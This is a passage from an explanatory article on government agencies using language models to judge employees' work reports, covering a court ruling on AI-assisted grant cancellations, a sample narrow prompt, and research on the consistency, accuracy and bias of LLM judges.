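McMahon ruled for the grantees on three grounds. First, DOGE had no authority to cancel the grants, because Congress gave the power over NEH funding to the agency's chair and an executive order can't transfer it. Second, officials violated the First Amendment by penalising grantees for views they associated with DEI and for a perceived connection with the previous administration. Third, officials violated equal protection by using characteristics such as race, religion and sex to choose which grants to cancel.

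ChatGPT classified two projects about veterans differently. It labeled a series of discussions on the experiences of Chinese American veterans as related to DEI. The other project offered literature about war to veterans, serving military personnel and, in separate forums, the West Texas community. ChatGPT's answer for that one was "no", on the grounds that it "focuses on veterans". Fox testified that he had done nothing to make sure that ChatGPT's interpretation of DEI wouldn't discriminate by race.

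The government argued that any discrimination in the labels came from ChatGPT. McMahon rejected that argument because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and adopted the answers, and the government couldn't name any grant that Fox had kept because he disagreed with ChatGPT's rationale. When officials adopt a model's classifications in this way, McMahon wrote, "those classifications are the Government's own for constitutional purposes". That reasoning isn't specific to grants, so it would probably also apply to an agency that adopted a model's verdicts on its staff.

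McMahon held that it didn't matter whether a project really concerned DEI, because the violation lay in cancelling grants for that reason. A carefully worded prompt with a precise definition of DEI would have made the government's list of grants more accurate, but cancelling them would still have been unlawful. An agency therefore has to ask whether its criterion is lawful separately from whether the model applies it correctly.

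The case also shows that an agency's files may contain little about a prompt. The government first produced 27 documents as the full record of its decision, and none mentioned the selection criteria, the keyword searches or ChatGPT. After McMahon ordered a proper search in December 2025, the government produced about 3,700 more, which showed how DOGE had chosen the grants. McMahon concluded that the government had misrepresented the first set as complete. An agency that uses a model judge should save the exact prompt, the model's version, the text the model received and every answer, because without them neither a court nor the agency can reconstruct what happened.

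The ruling doesn't directly address the firing of employees. McMahon had already dismissed the claims about staff cuts at the NEH. The Fifth Amendment's due process clause appears in the opinion only because courts read a guarantee of equal protection into it. The case did not settle what notice or hearing the government owes anyone before taking something away. McMahon also left open the grantees' claim that the cancellations were arbitrary under the Administrative Procedure Act, the general law on how agencies make decisions. The judgment comes from a single district court, so it is subject to appeal and doesn't bind other courts.

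### A better prompt for a work report

These failures suggest several changes to a prompt for judging work reports. It should ask a narrow question, define its terms, let the model say that it can't tell, and require evidence before a verdict. For example:

> Below are an employee's weekly work report and the written standards for the employee's position. For each standard, answer this question: according to the report, did the employee do work that week that falls under the standard?
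>
> Work falls under a standard if the standard names the task, or if the task is a necessary step in one that it names. Ignore style, spelling and length.
>
> Answer "yes", "no" or "cannot tell". Before a "yes" or "no", copy the exact words from the report that support it. Answer "no" only if the report states that the employee did not do the work. If the report does not mention the work, or is vague or incomplete, answer "cannot tell" and name a record or person that could settle the question.
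>
> Do not give an overall score, rate the employee or the need for the position, or recommend any action.

If one of the dam engineer's standards is to inspect spillway gates on schedule, the model should copy the bullet about the two inspections and answer "yes". "Worked with the team on the new emergency plan" is too vague to show that the engineer met a standard for drafting emergency plans, so the model should answer "cannot tell" and perhaps suggest asking the team's leader. It should also answer "cannot tell" for any standard that the security matter might concern.

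If the model must quote the report exactly, an ordinary program can check whether the quoted words appear there. This check would catch invented evidence but not a misreading of real evidence. In the ceiling lifts case, a model that followed these rules would have had nothing to quote and answered "cannot tell". In the history of plastics case, it could have quoted the description accurately and still answered "yes", because the problem was the missing definition.

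The case for this prompt rests on two failures, not on experiments comparing it with alternatives. A model might still answer "yes" to a vague bullet, or change its verdict if someone reworded the instructions. An agency would have to test the prompt on its own reports before relying on it even for this narrow question.

Even if the model followed the instructions perfectly, a "yes" would mean only that the engineer claims to have inspected the gates. It would not show whether the work was good or the post was needed. The clearer criterion could also make the reports less informative. After Lavingia published his code, contractors wrote to ask him how to keep their contracts from being cut. Employees who knew this prompt could copy phrases from their standards into their bullets and get a "yes" for each.

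"Cannot tell" also protects employees only if officials then investigate. A manager with a 30-day deadline and thousands of these answers might treat them as a "no", which would repeat the mistake about the ceiling lifts. And no wording can restrain officials who have already decided what to cut. A "no" from ChatGPT was supposed to mean that a grant had nothing to do with DEI, but DOGE cancelled hundreds of grants that had never been labelled as DEI.

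## Testing whether the same report gets the same verdict

Even with a carefully written prompt, a model judge may give the same work report a different verdict when someone runs the prompt again, rewords the instructions, rearranges the material or switches to another model. An agency should test these four causes separately because they have different remedies.

| Possible cause | What the tester changes | What stays the same | What to report |
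|---|---|---|---|
| Random variation | Nothing; the tester reruns the prompt with saved answers switched off | Reports, prompt, model version, settings | Share of verdicts that change, and Cohen's kappa |
| Wording | The instructions, but not their meaning | Reports, model version, settings | Agreement across wordings, minus agreement between identical runs |
| Order or format | The order of the reports, or the layout and style of each one | The facts in each report, prompt, model version | Share of verdicts that change, and whether one position does better |
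| Model or version | The model | A fixed set of reports, and the prompt | Shift in the average score, and share of verdicts that change |

Most of the evidence on these tests comes from studies in which a model compares or grades text that other models wrote. Studies of essays and résumés come closer to work reports, but none of the studies below used work reports or staff appraisals. Most of the models they tested as judges are older or smaller than the best current ones. Their figures are therefore better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it would go wrong in an agency.

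### Repeated runs and Cohen's kappa

Suppose an agency runs a model judge twice over the same 1,000 work reports, and each run flags 100 employees for possible removal. The two runs agree on 88% of the reports, only six points more than the 82% expected if each run flagged 10% of employees at random. Two random runs would both flag 1% of employees (0.1 × 0.1) and both pass 81% (0.9 × 0.9).

Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It measures how much of the possible agreement beyond chance the two runs achieved:

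κ = (pₒ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

Here pₒ is the observed agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance. In the example,

κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) = 0.06 / 0.18 ≈ 0.33

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement no better than chance. Here, a kappa of 0.33 means that the two runs give different verdicts on 120 employees. Each run flags 60 people whom the other passes, and only 40 people are flagged by both. Most of the employees flagged by one run would therefore have passed if the agency had used the other.

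Raw agreement is most misleading when flags are rare. If each run had flagged half the staff and the two runs had still agreed on 88%, kappa would be 0.76. *Rating Roulette* (Haldar and Hockenmaier, 2025) gives a more extreme case, in which 95% of items get the same label. Two raters who assigned labels at random at that rate would agree 90.5% of the time, so an observed agreement of 90% would be slightly worse than chance. An agency looking for the few employees whose work is unacceptable would be in much the same position, so it should report both kappa and the number of people flagged by both runs.

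Matching totals from both runs are weak evidence that the same people were flagged each time. Yorke (2026), in *Behind Aggregate Scores*, had GPT-4.1 compare two models' answers to 500 questions in three identical runs. Yorke set the temperature, which controls how much randomness goes into choosing each word, to zero. Models on a provider's servers often vary their answers even at this setting, though in principle they should give the same answer every time. The overall scores were within about one point of each other on a 100-point scale, but an average of 21.2% of the individual outcomes changed between any two runs. The overall scores stayed close because changes in opposite directions mostly cancelled out.

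Rerunning the prompt changed 43.4% of the outcomes that had been exact ties, but only about 5% of the clearest ones. If the same is true of work reports, luck will matter most for employees near the cut-off.

Haldar and Hockenmaier ran three open models three times each, with some randomness left on. They measured agreement between runs with Krippendorff's alpha, a relative of kappa that can handle more than two runs. When the models decided whether a summary was consistent with its source article, alpha ranged from 0.33 for Llama 3.1 to 0.79 for Qwen 3. When they chose the better of two conversations, alpha ranged from 0.27 to 0.56, and even Qwen 3 gave the same verdict in all three runs only 61.3% of the time.

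Repeatability was better for student essays, which are more like work reports because a person wrote them and the model scores them one at a time. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 models each scored 977 Portuguese essays at least three times. For nine of the models, a single score had a reliability of at least 0.80. The other three reached that level when two scores were averaged.

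Some of the variation depends on whether the model reasons before it answers. In Yorke's tests, repeating a comparison unchanged altered 17.7% to 21.2% of outcomes when GPT-4.1 reasoned first, but only 2.0% to 7.0% when it returned a bare label. A prompt that makes the model quote its evidence before giving a verdict, as a careful agency would want, may therefore be less repeatable than one that requests only the verdict, but that alone is not a good reason to choose the simpler prompt. With Yorke's default criteria, the model called 43.5% of comparisons ties when it returned a bare label, compared with 18.5% when it reasoned first, so part of the bare-label version's stability may have come from failing to distinguish the answers.

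Kappa, which corrects agreement for chance, also has to be calculated on the same cases as raw agreement if the two are to be compared. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, tested 21 judges from nine providers on three benchmarks and collected about 541,000 judgments. On MT-Bench, a set of chatbot conversations that people had compared, kappa between the judges and the human labels was 33.8 to 41.3 percentage points below raw agreement. They attribute this gap to chance agreement, which can explain only a small part of it. With three possible labels and chance agreement of a third, raw agreement of 0.85 gives a kappa of 0.78, but they report about 0.48. Their raw figure leaves out comparisons that people had called a tie, and kappa probably includes them, which would explain much of the rest. The advice to report kappa is still sound, but the gap of 33 to 41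 points is not a general measure of how much raw agreement overstates a judge's performance.

### Rewording the instructions

Some verdicts change even when the prompt stays the same, so a tester measuring sensitivity to wording needs to separate those changes from the ones the wording causes. In *JudgeSense*, Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026) had each judge assess every item four times, twice with each of two wordings. One wording was "Is this statement factually correct?" and the other was "Is the following statement accurate?", both with a yes or no answer. They took the share of verdicts that matched across wordings and subtracted the share that matched between identical prompts.

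Claude Haiku 4.5 rated summaries from 1 to 5 on how well they held together. Its ratings matched 99.8% of the time when the prompt was identical and 79.2% of the time when the prompt was reworded.

Bellibatlu and colleagues tested 25 judges on 880 items that people had already labelled. Rewording led to average losses of 18.1 points on the coherence ratings, 5.7 on factual accuracy, 4.5 on choosing the better answer and 3.4 on choosing the more relevant passage. They treated anything under two points as too small to matter in practice. After they allowed for the similarity between models from the same company, only the losses on coherence and factual accuracy were clearly above that threshold.

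Much of the difference came from the rating scale. When Bellibatlu and colleagues reduced the five coherence ratings to "high" and "low", the average loss fell from 18.1 points to 7.4. This favours asking a model whether a report mentions a task over asking it for a grade out of five. However, a two-way answer can hide a change in the model's assessment that is too small to change the label. Most of the changes on the five-point scale were of a single point, which would still matter to an employee if the agency investigated everyone who scored 2 or less.

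Nobody independently checked that the study's 40 pairs of instructions asked for the same judgement, so some of the changed verdicts may have been reasonable responses to a different question. The judges also included no OpenAI models. But the study is much better than the version that Bellibatlu and colleagues withdrew, which always put the correct answer first in comparisons, so a judge that answered "A" every time would have looked both accurate and perfectly stable.

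They also found that the software around a model affects its consistency. When they ran Haiku through an agent program that handled 50 items at a time, its agreement with itself on coherence fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, even though the wording was unchanged. An agency should therefore test a judge inside the system that staff will use. It should also be careful with the subtraction, because a judge that often disagrees with itself has less agreement to lose when the wording changes, which can make it look insensitive to wording.

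Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, took a more elaborate approach. Item response theory comes from educational testing, where it separates a student's ability from the difficulty of the questions. Choi and colleagues used it to separate the quality of a text from the effect of the prompt. They gave judges an original prompt and versions with typing errors, extra line breaks or synonyms, then fitted this model:

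P(score ≥ k) = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(θ − βₖ)))

Here θ is the estimated quality of the text, which stays the same for every version of the prompt. Each version has its own α, which measures how sharply scores respond to quality, and its own thresholds βₖ, which determine how good a text must be to get a score of k or more. Suppose a report has a θ of 1, and the prompt has an α of 2 and a threshold of 0.5 for a score of 4. The report then has a 73% chance of scoring at least 4. If rewording the prompt raises the threshold to 1, the chance falls to 50%, although the report hasn't changed.

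Choi and colleagues counted a judge as acceptable on a criterion if it met two conditions. The spread of estimated quality among texts with the same score had to vary by less than 10% across the prompt versions, and at least 70% of the variation in estimated quality had to reflect differences between texts rather than uncertainty in the estimates. The same judge could pass on one criterion and fail on another. When rating news summaries, GPT-4o passed on relevance, consistency and fluency, but the spread varied by 29% on coherence. GPT-4o-mini passed on relevance and coherence, but the spread varied by 60% on fluency and 92% on consistency. An agency that asks for separate scores on, say, initiative and teamwork would need to test each one.

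Choi and colleagues describe θ as genuine quality, but this part of their method estimates θ from the judge's own scores. A judge that consistently gave longer reports higher scores could therefore still pass both tests.

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025) present the main challenge to research on prompt sensitivity in *Flaw or Artifact?*. They tested seven models on questions from six benchmarks, using 12 prompt templates, and argued that much of the reported sensitivity came from crude scoring. An automatic scorer may look for an answer in a particular format and mark a correct answer wrong because the model phrased it differently. Under such scoring, Gemma 2's accuracy on a set of school science questions had a standard deviation of 0.28 across templates. The standard deviation fell to 0.005 when another model judged whether the answers were correct.

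That is good evidence about the models answering the questions but much weaker evidence about judges, because Hua and colleagues reworded the questions and left the judge's instructions largely fixed. They also gave the judge the correct answer. Crude scoring is unlikely to explain the JudgeSense results either, since those judges had to choose from a few fixed labels.

Still, the study suggests that a judge can be very stable when it only has to compare a text with a known answer. On the science questions, Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o-mini gave almost identical results as judges. *Auditing Long-Term Memory Evaluation* (2026) reports similar stability in 864 judgments of answers to factual questions. With the prompt unchanged, GPT-4o gave every answer the same label in all three runs, and a different template changed its verdict on only one question. Checking whether a report mentions an inspection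 that the agency has on record is a task of this kind, but the agency has no answer key for deciding whether the engineer's job is "mission-critical."

### Order and format

Norman and colleagues tested for position bias by showing judges each pair of answers in both orders. A judge that ignored position would choose the first answer half the time. Qwen 3 8B was 19 percentage points away from an even split, although it had the highest repeatability of the judges tested, at 0.992. Gemini 2.5 Flash was 12.5 points away, with a repeatability of 0.988. A judge can be both repeatable and biased, since one that always chose the first answer would be perfectly repeatable. Claude Opus 4.6 showed almost no position bias, at 0.4 points from an even split.

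Presentation order can also affect decisions about people. In *Can AI Judge You?*, Roy, Majumdar and Deb (2026) tested four models on 210 AI-written résumés for 14 jobs. They had added or removed particular qualifications, so they knew which résumé in each pair was stronger. All four models chose the stronger résumé much more often when it came second. When it came first, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and Nemotron-3-Ultra chose it less than half the time. In lists of four, the strongest candidate was most likely to be chosen when listed last.

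*The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026) found that GPT-4o-mini favoured the answer shown first, which won most of the repeated comparisons on 21 of 29 questions. An agency couldn't correct for this kind of order bias with a standard adjustment, because its direction varies. Scoring each employee's report in a separate prompt avoids comparisons between employees. If the software puts many reports into one prompt to save money, a tester should shuffle them and run them again.

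The format of a report is harder to test because employees choose it themselves. *Competence-Preserving Resume Perturbations Expose Presentation Sensitivity in LLM Screening* (Chen and Xiao, 2026) compares résumés that describe the same competence with different wording, structure and polish. Changing the presentation reversed 29.6% of Llama-3.1-8B's decisions between pairs of candidates and 41.4% of Mistral-7B's. These are small models, and larger ones may do better. Llama was the best of those tested at picking the stronger candidate, so a model can be fairly good at choosing between candidates and still depend heavily on presentation.

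An agency could run the same test by rewriting a sample of work reports in several styles without changing the facts. For instance, "Inspected the spillway gates at two dams and found no defects" could become two terse fragments or a long formal sentence. Someone who knows the work should check that the versions are equivalent before the model scores them.

### Changing the model or its version

Yorke also replaced GPT-4.1 with Gemini 2.5 Flash while keeping the instructions the same. The overall score moved by only 0.18 points, but 38.3% of the individual outcomes changed. Weighted kappa, which gives partial credit for near agreement, was 0.44 between the two models, compared with 0.76 between identical runs of GPT-4.1. Yorke ran the Gemini comparison only once, several months before the main experiment, so it is less reliable than the other results.

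Models can also differ in how harshly they mark. In Sunkavalli's study, which used Portuguese essays marked out of 1,000, the most lenient judge's scores averaged 30 points above the human scores, and the harshest judge's averaged 189 points below. All 12 judges' scores correlated about equally well with the human scores, so an agency that chose a model by its correlation wouldn't have noticed the difference. Roy and colleagues found that the score that best separated a model's own "shortlist" and "reject" decisions ranged from 53 to 73 out of 100, depending on the model, so a cut-off chosen for one model may be wrong for another.

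A new version of a model can cause the same problem. Sunkavalli found that moving from Claude Sonnet 4.5 to Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average essay score by 133 points, while moving from Amazon's Nova Lite to Nova 2 Lite raised it by 125. If an agency upgraded its judge halfway through the year, its staff could suddenly appear worse or better at their jobs.

An agency can detect such shifts by rescoring a fixed set of reports at regular intervals. *Validity Arguments For Constructed Response Scoring Using Generative Artificial Intelligence Applications* (2025) recommends this for exams, where it separates changes in the model from changes in the people taking the test. In Sunkavalli's data, rescoring 20 essays was usually enough to detect four of the five changes of model, but the smallest change, of 19 points, needed about 100. Adjusting the new scores using 100 human-marked essays removed,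 on average, almost all of the 133-point drop.

An agency can ask its provider for a specific version of a model, which prevents silent updates, but the provider may later withdraw that version. One of Sunkavalli's judges became unavailable partway through the study when its provider retired it from general access. If this happened to an agency, it could no longer rerun the model that had scored an employee, so it should complete its repeat tests before acting on any score.

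### What averaging can repair

As with supervisors' ratings, averaging several scores from an unstable judge reduces random variation. Suppose that each score is the sum of the correct score T, a bias B that affects every run and a random error E. The average of n runs is then

average score = T + B + average of E

If the random errors are independent and have a standard deviation of σ, their average over n runs has a standard deviation of σ/√n. For example, if σ were 0.6 points, averaging nine runs would give a standard deviation of 0.2. But if the judge takes half a point off every report written in plain language, averaging more runs will not remove that deduction.

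Yagubyan estimated how many runs a stable verdict needs by having two small OpenAI models compare the same pairs of answers 50 times each. On average, 13.6% of the runs disagreed with the majority verdict for the pair. Eleven runs were enough for the majority verdict to match the 50-run verdict 95% of the time. The answers were deliberately close in quality and their order varied between runs, so clearer cases in a fixed order would probably need fewer runs. An agency should also record how the runs split, because the majority verdict alone would not show that an employee flagged in six of 11 runs is a borderline case.

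More stable scores are not necessarily much more accurate. In Haldar and Hockenmaier's summary test, taking the majority of three runs improved accuracy by 1.2 to 2.5 percentage points. *Comparative Evaluation of LLM-Based Review Paradigms for Academic Paper Quality Assessment* (2026) reports that GPT-4o-mini's ratings of papers from their abstracts had a reliability of only 0.417. The standard formula for averaging implies that five ratings would raise this to about 0.78, but the correlation with the reference standard rose only from 0.396 to 0.482.

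In *LLM-as-a-judge validity is strongly task-dependent across physics assessment formats* (2026), DeepSeek-V3.2 marked the same 60 essays six times. Its rankings correlated at about 0.85 between runs, but only at about 0.1 with the human ranking. Sunkavalli notes that replication makes a biased estimate more precise without removing the bias.

Rerunning a single prompt doesn't remove the effect of its wording. In a small test by Yagubyan, switching to an equivalent prompt changed the majority verdict across 20 runs in five of 20 cases. Averaging over several wordings makes the result depend less on any one of them, but it doesn't correct a fault they all share, such as an undefined term. When a model compares two reports, showing them in both orders and averaging the results cancels a simple preference for one position.

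Using several different models can reduce the biases that are peculiar to one of them. How much it helps depends on whether the models make different mistakes. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, had nine models from seven families decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither. Kohli then calculated how many independent judges would carry as much information as the panel:

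effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

Here k is the number of judges and r is the average correlation between their errors. For nine judges with a correlation of 0.391, the formula gives 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2 independent judges. All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas the expected number for nine independent judges is less than one. Unanimous verdicts were right only 90.9% of the time.

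On that task, the panel's accuracy was 72.0% and its best member's was 71.8%. On a similar set of sentences, the panel scored 77.7% and the best member 84.2%. This comparison somewhat understates the panel's usefulness, because an agency would need many reports with known correct verdicts to find out which judge was best. Panels can also outperform all their members, as a panel of 21 judge configurations did in *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of labels for online shopping products, although that panel was equivalent to only about 2.6 independent votes. Errors correlated at 0.53 between judges from the same model family and 0.34 between judges from different families, so adding a new family helped more than adding another prompt.

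An agency shouldn't present matching verdicts from nine models as if nine people had reached them independently. The models probably share some errors because their training was similar, and none of them would have the information the employee had to leave out of the report.

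## Testing whether the verdicts are right and fair

Since a repeatable verdict can still be wrong, an agency also needs something to compare the verdicts with, which researchers call a reference standard. There is no answer key for the value of a dam engineer's week, so the agency has to use a substitute, and each available one has a weakness.

| Reference standard | What it offers | Main weakness |
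|---|---|---|
| Supervisors' ratings | Knowledge of work that the report leaves out | Noisy, often inflated, and open to some of the same biases as the model |
| Expert panel reading the full file | A judgment based on the work itself | Expensive, and blind to work that left no record |
| Objective outputs, such as the share of claims decided correctly | A figure that doesn't depend on how anyone writes | Available for few jobs, and affected by how hard the cases were |
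| Planted errors or differences | A right answer, because the tester put it there | Shows only whether the judge notices what the tester planted |

All four concern the work, so no amount of agreement with any of them would validate a "mission-critical" label.

Noise in the reference standard also makes a judge look worse than it is. If the errors in a rating are random, then

observed correlation = correlation with an error-free rating × √(reliability of the rating)

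If a single supervisor's ratings have a reliability of .52, the older estimate, even a perfect judge would correlate with them at only about .72. Correcting for this unreliability raises an observed correlation of .50 to about .69, which is the judge's estimated correlation with error-free ratings. But the correction deals only with random error. If supervisors and the model both favour people who write well, that shared bias will inflate the corrected figure and be mistaken for accuracy.

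An expert panel is probably the best check on a model's verdicts for a sample of employees, if the experts rate each file separately and don't see the model's score first. Testing with planted differences costs much less, so an agency could use it to rule out poor models before paying for a panel.

### How well models rate people's work

The most relevant study is *From Text to Insight* (*Personnel Psychology*, 2026), which covers 744 texts that people produced in knowledge-based tasks. Human evaluators and five models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, rated the texts, and panels of outside experts provided the reference standard. The best models' ratings correlated with the experts' consensus at up to .62, compared with .50 for the human evaluators' pooled ratings.

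This is good evidence that a model can rate some written work at least as well as ordinary human raters. It is weaker evidence that a model can identify the worst performers. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a correlation of .62 would mean that only about a third of the people in the model's bottom 5% were also in the experts' bottom 5%. The models also read the work itself, whereas a work report only describes it, so the result supports having a model rate the engineer's seepage memo but not the bullet that says the engineer sent one.

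*When Algorithms Rate Performance* (Rilke and Sliwka, 2026) shows how much a model's ratings depend on the information it receives. Rilke and Sliwka first asked GPT-5-mini to rate the chief executives of S&P 500 companies from only their name, their company and the year. About 60% got the middle rating, "meets expectations". When the prompt told the model to give the lowest rating to the worst fifth, it gave that rating to 0.2% of the executives. Human raters are lenient in the same way, and Rilke and Sliwka suggest that models pick this up from their training text.

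The model did much better with objective figures. In an earlier experiment, workers had typed out the text in 100 hard-to-read images, spread over ten pages. Human raters saw a worker's result on one random page, along with the average for all workers, and estimated the worker's overall score. Rilke and Sliwka gave GPT-5-mini the same information. Its ratings closely followed a simple rule:

rating = 20.2 + 0.525 × percentage correct on the page

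The model would give a worker who got 30% on the page a rating of about 36, between that result and the overall average of 42.5. This is sensible because one page is a noisy sample of all ten. Human raters added almost 10 points when they knew the rating would set the worker's bonus, but the model didn't. After allowing for how unrepresentative the page was, the model's average error was smaller than theirs by 8.9 points without a bonus and 12.6 with one.

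An agency with reliable figures on its benefits examiners' work could probably get similar gains. But it might not need a language model, since a simple spreadsheet formula could apply the rule above. Where no such figures exist, asking the model for a fixed share of low ratings is a poor way to correct leniency. The model may comply, as GPT-5-mini did when it rated job applications in groups of five, but then a request for a bottom fifth will produce low ratings even in an office where everybody does acceptable work.

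Universities offer a case closer to public employment. *Large Language Models for Departmental Expert Review Quality Scores* (Langfeldt, Aksnes and colleagues, 2026) compared three models' scores for 58 journal articles with the internal ratings of the department whose staff wrote them. Departments may use such ratings to support appointments and promotions. The correlations were moderate, even when the models read the whole article instead of only the title and abstract. With only 58 articles, an observed correlation of .5 would be compatible with a true one from about .28 to .67.

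In *Measuring Validity in LLM-based Resume Screening*, Castleman, Shen and colleagues (2026) had models write résumés that met the requirements of 186 job descriptions. Like Roy and colleagues, they then added or removed relevant qualifications, in this case one to three. This let them know which candidate was better without using human ratings. When the candidates differed by three qualifications, Claude Sonnet 4 chose correctly 99% of the time. When they differed by one, it chose correctly 87% or 93% of the time and GPT-4o-mini only 50% or 59%, depending on which model had written the résumés.

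Most of the errors were refusals to choose, which are less harmful than wrong choices if a person then looks at the case. But when two candidates were equally qualified, many of the models picked one anyway, sometimes with an invented reason such as "better formatting" when the formatting was similar. The share of correct choices was 9 percentage points lower on average for real résumés.

An agency could test a language model by removing one substantial task from a copy of each work report and checking whether the full version scores higher. If the model's scores don't distinguish the two versions, it isn't worth testing further. Passing would show only that its scores depend on what a report contains.

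### What agreement figures hide

Reviews of scientific papers show that a language model can produce plausible assessments without checking much. In *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?*, Alharbi (2026) had two open models, Qwen2.5-VL-72B and Pixtral-Large, write 9,900 reviews of 165 papers submitted to a machine learning conference. Human reviewers had given the clear rejects an average of 3.4 out of 10 and the clear accepts 6.8. Working from the text alone, the models gave every group an average between 7.0 and 7.2.

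Alharbi also planted 145 errors in 55 of the papers. One error changed a speed-up to 2.5-fold in the abstract but left it at 2.25 in the results. The models found 12.1% of the errors. Adding one sentence that told them to cross-check the paper's claims raised this to 22.2%. About half of the reviews written without access to the figures described figures anyway.

Both models are well behind the best current ones, so their detection rates may be a poor guide to what an agency would get today. The method is well suited to work reports. A tester could change a report so that it mentions two inspections in one bullet and three in another, or give the model a case log that contradicts the report, and count how often the model detects the contradiction.

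A model that ranks texts well may still score them too high, and by different amounts for different qualities. *When Can We Trust LLMs in Mental Health?* (Badawi, Rahimi and colleagues, 2025) compared four models' ratings of replies to people seeking support with those of three experts with psychiatric training. The raters scored ten replies for each of 1,000 conversations on seven attributes, from 1 to 5. On average, GPT-4o's scores were 0.82 points higher than the experts' for empathy but only 0.22 higher for safety. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's scores for informativeness were 0.10 lower than the experts'.

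Badawi and colleagues used two versions of the intraclass correlation, a measure of agreement that normally runs from 0 to 1. The consistency version ignores a constant difference between raters, while the absolute version counts it as disagreement. For GPT-4o on empathy, consistency was 0.84 and absolute agreement was 0.29. If an agency reported only the consistency figure, officials might think they could safely apply a cut-off that human raters had used to the model's scores.

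The consistency figures also make the judges look better than they are, because Badawi and colleagues calculated them from scores averaged over all the conversations. The figures therefore show how well a judge ranks nine AI systems, not how well it ranks individual replies. On individual replies, Claude's informativeness scores had a mean squared error of 0.83, which corresponds to a typical miss of about 0.9 points on a five-point scale, even though its average was almost right. Such averaging could help an agency compare whole offices, but it can't help an employee facing dismissal.

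Adjusting a model's scores to a human-marked sample, as after a change of model, can correct a constant difference from human marks. In Sunkavalli's essay study, this reduced the share of false fails at a pass mark from 56% to 10% in the worst case, but it did not remove the judges' disagreements about particular essays. Sunkavalli also found a halo effect, in which scores for separate qualities partly reflected a common impression. Scoring each quality in its own prompt halved this effect. *From Text to Insight* reports little halo effect in newer models, so the problem may be fading.

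Agreement between models is a poor substitute for human judgment. *Potential and Perils of Large Language Models as Judges* (2025) studied how well models assess themes in free text. Three models agreed with human ratings 76% to 79% of the time, while two of the models tested agreed with each other 87% of the time. An agency that used one model to validate another would get the higher figure but learn less about whether the verdicts are right.

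Good agreement may also depend on the set-up that produced it. According to *LLM Raters of Writing and Reasoning*, GPT-4o agreed with human markers of school students' writing with a kappa of .73 to .75 when the prompt included a marking guide and examples. Agreement fell to about zero when the researchers removed both the context in the prompts and human oversight. They changed both at once, so the result doesn't show which mattered more. A vendor's agreement figure is therefore of little use to an agency that runs the same model with a shorter prompt and no human oversight.

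### Changing one feature and holding the rest fixed

A judge can be accurate on average and still treat some people worse than others. The usual test is to make two versions of a text that differ only in one feature that should not matter, such as the author's name, and see whether the verdict changes.

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, did this with 14 models and 24,024 pairs of job applications for each. The two candidates in a pair had the same education, work history, age and gender, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively White name. Only the pairs with different outcomes contribute to the gap:

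gap = (pairs where only the White-named candidate passed − pairs where only the Black-named candidate passed) / all pairs

GPT-3.5-turbo, a model from 2023, favoured White names by 2.12 percentage points ((953 − 443) / 24,024). None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Nine favoured Black names, by 0.4 to 3.0 points, and four showed no clear difference. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no significant gap by race or gender. An agency therefore can't assume that a model has the bias people expect, or that the next version will have the same bias.

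The gap can also hide how often changing a name changes the answer. Llama-3.1-8B gave different answers in 3,643 pairs, about 15% of the total, but many of these differences cancelled out. Some may have nothing to do with race, because a small model might react to any change of name. A tester can check this by also swapping names from the same group and comparing the results.

Whole-number scores can hide a model's small preferences. Suppose a model gives a report a 90% probability of a 4 and a 10% probability of a 3, but with a different name on the report, the probabilities are 60% and 40%. If the software always takes the most likely score, both versions get a 4, although their averages are 3.9 and 3.6. *Prestige over merit* (2025) describes an audit of nine models as reviewers, in which biases that looked weak in the stated ratings showed up in these probabilities. Such hidden preferences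 would matter most for employees near a cut-off.

Studies of prestige bias have had mixed results. *Prestige over merit* cites experiments in which models rated papers more highly when they appeared to come from leading institutions. Alharbi found no such effect. Qwen's average score was 7.44 with prestigious affiliations, 7.38 with obscure ones and 7.43 with none. This null result is useful but limited, because the models gave nearly every paper a similar score, good or bad, which left less room for favouritism to appear.

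An agency should remove names from work reports before scoring them. Names are easier to remove than other cues, which are part of the text.

| Feature | How it could affect the verdict | What the tester does |
|---|---|---|
| Dialect or second-language English | The model takes unusual grammar for careless work | Rewrites the same facts in standard English |
| Disability | A mention of an accommodation suggests lower output | Adds or removes the mention |
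| Leave | Fewer working days produce fewer accomplishments | Compares short weeks that do and don't mention leave |
| Occupation | The model knows what good work looks like in some jobs but not others | Compares its accuracy across occupations |
| Polish | Fluent prose passes for good work | Varies the style and keeps the facts |

Someone who knows the work should again check each rewritten pair. Rewritten pairs can't test the effect of occupation, because turning a nurse's report into a software engineer's changes the work it describes. The tester has to compare the judge with a reference standard in each occupation instead. Castleman and colleagues found that GPT-5 correctly declined to choose between equally qualified software engineers 98% of the time, but between equally qualified nurse practitioners only 84% of the time.

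Swap tests can also miss unfairness that comes from the work itself. If managers give disabled employees less visible tasks, those employees' reports will describe less impressive work, and a model that ignores every mention of disability will still rate them lower. An agency also needs to compare error rates across real groups of employees.

### Scores during protected leave

A lawsuit filed in July 2026 alleges that AI tools at Meta scored employees' productivity while they were on protected leave, which employers may not lawfully hold against them. Meta denies the allegation. A judge refused to block the company's layoffs, but that alone doesn't establish whether the allegation is true.

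A tool that counts weekly output without the leave records could penalise people for taking leave even if nobody intended it to, though the suit is not evidence that a model did so. A language model that reads "On leave Thursday and Friday" might or might not make the right allowance.

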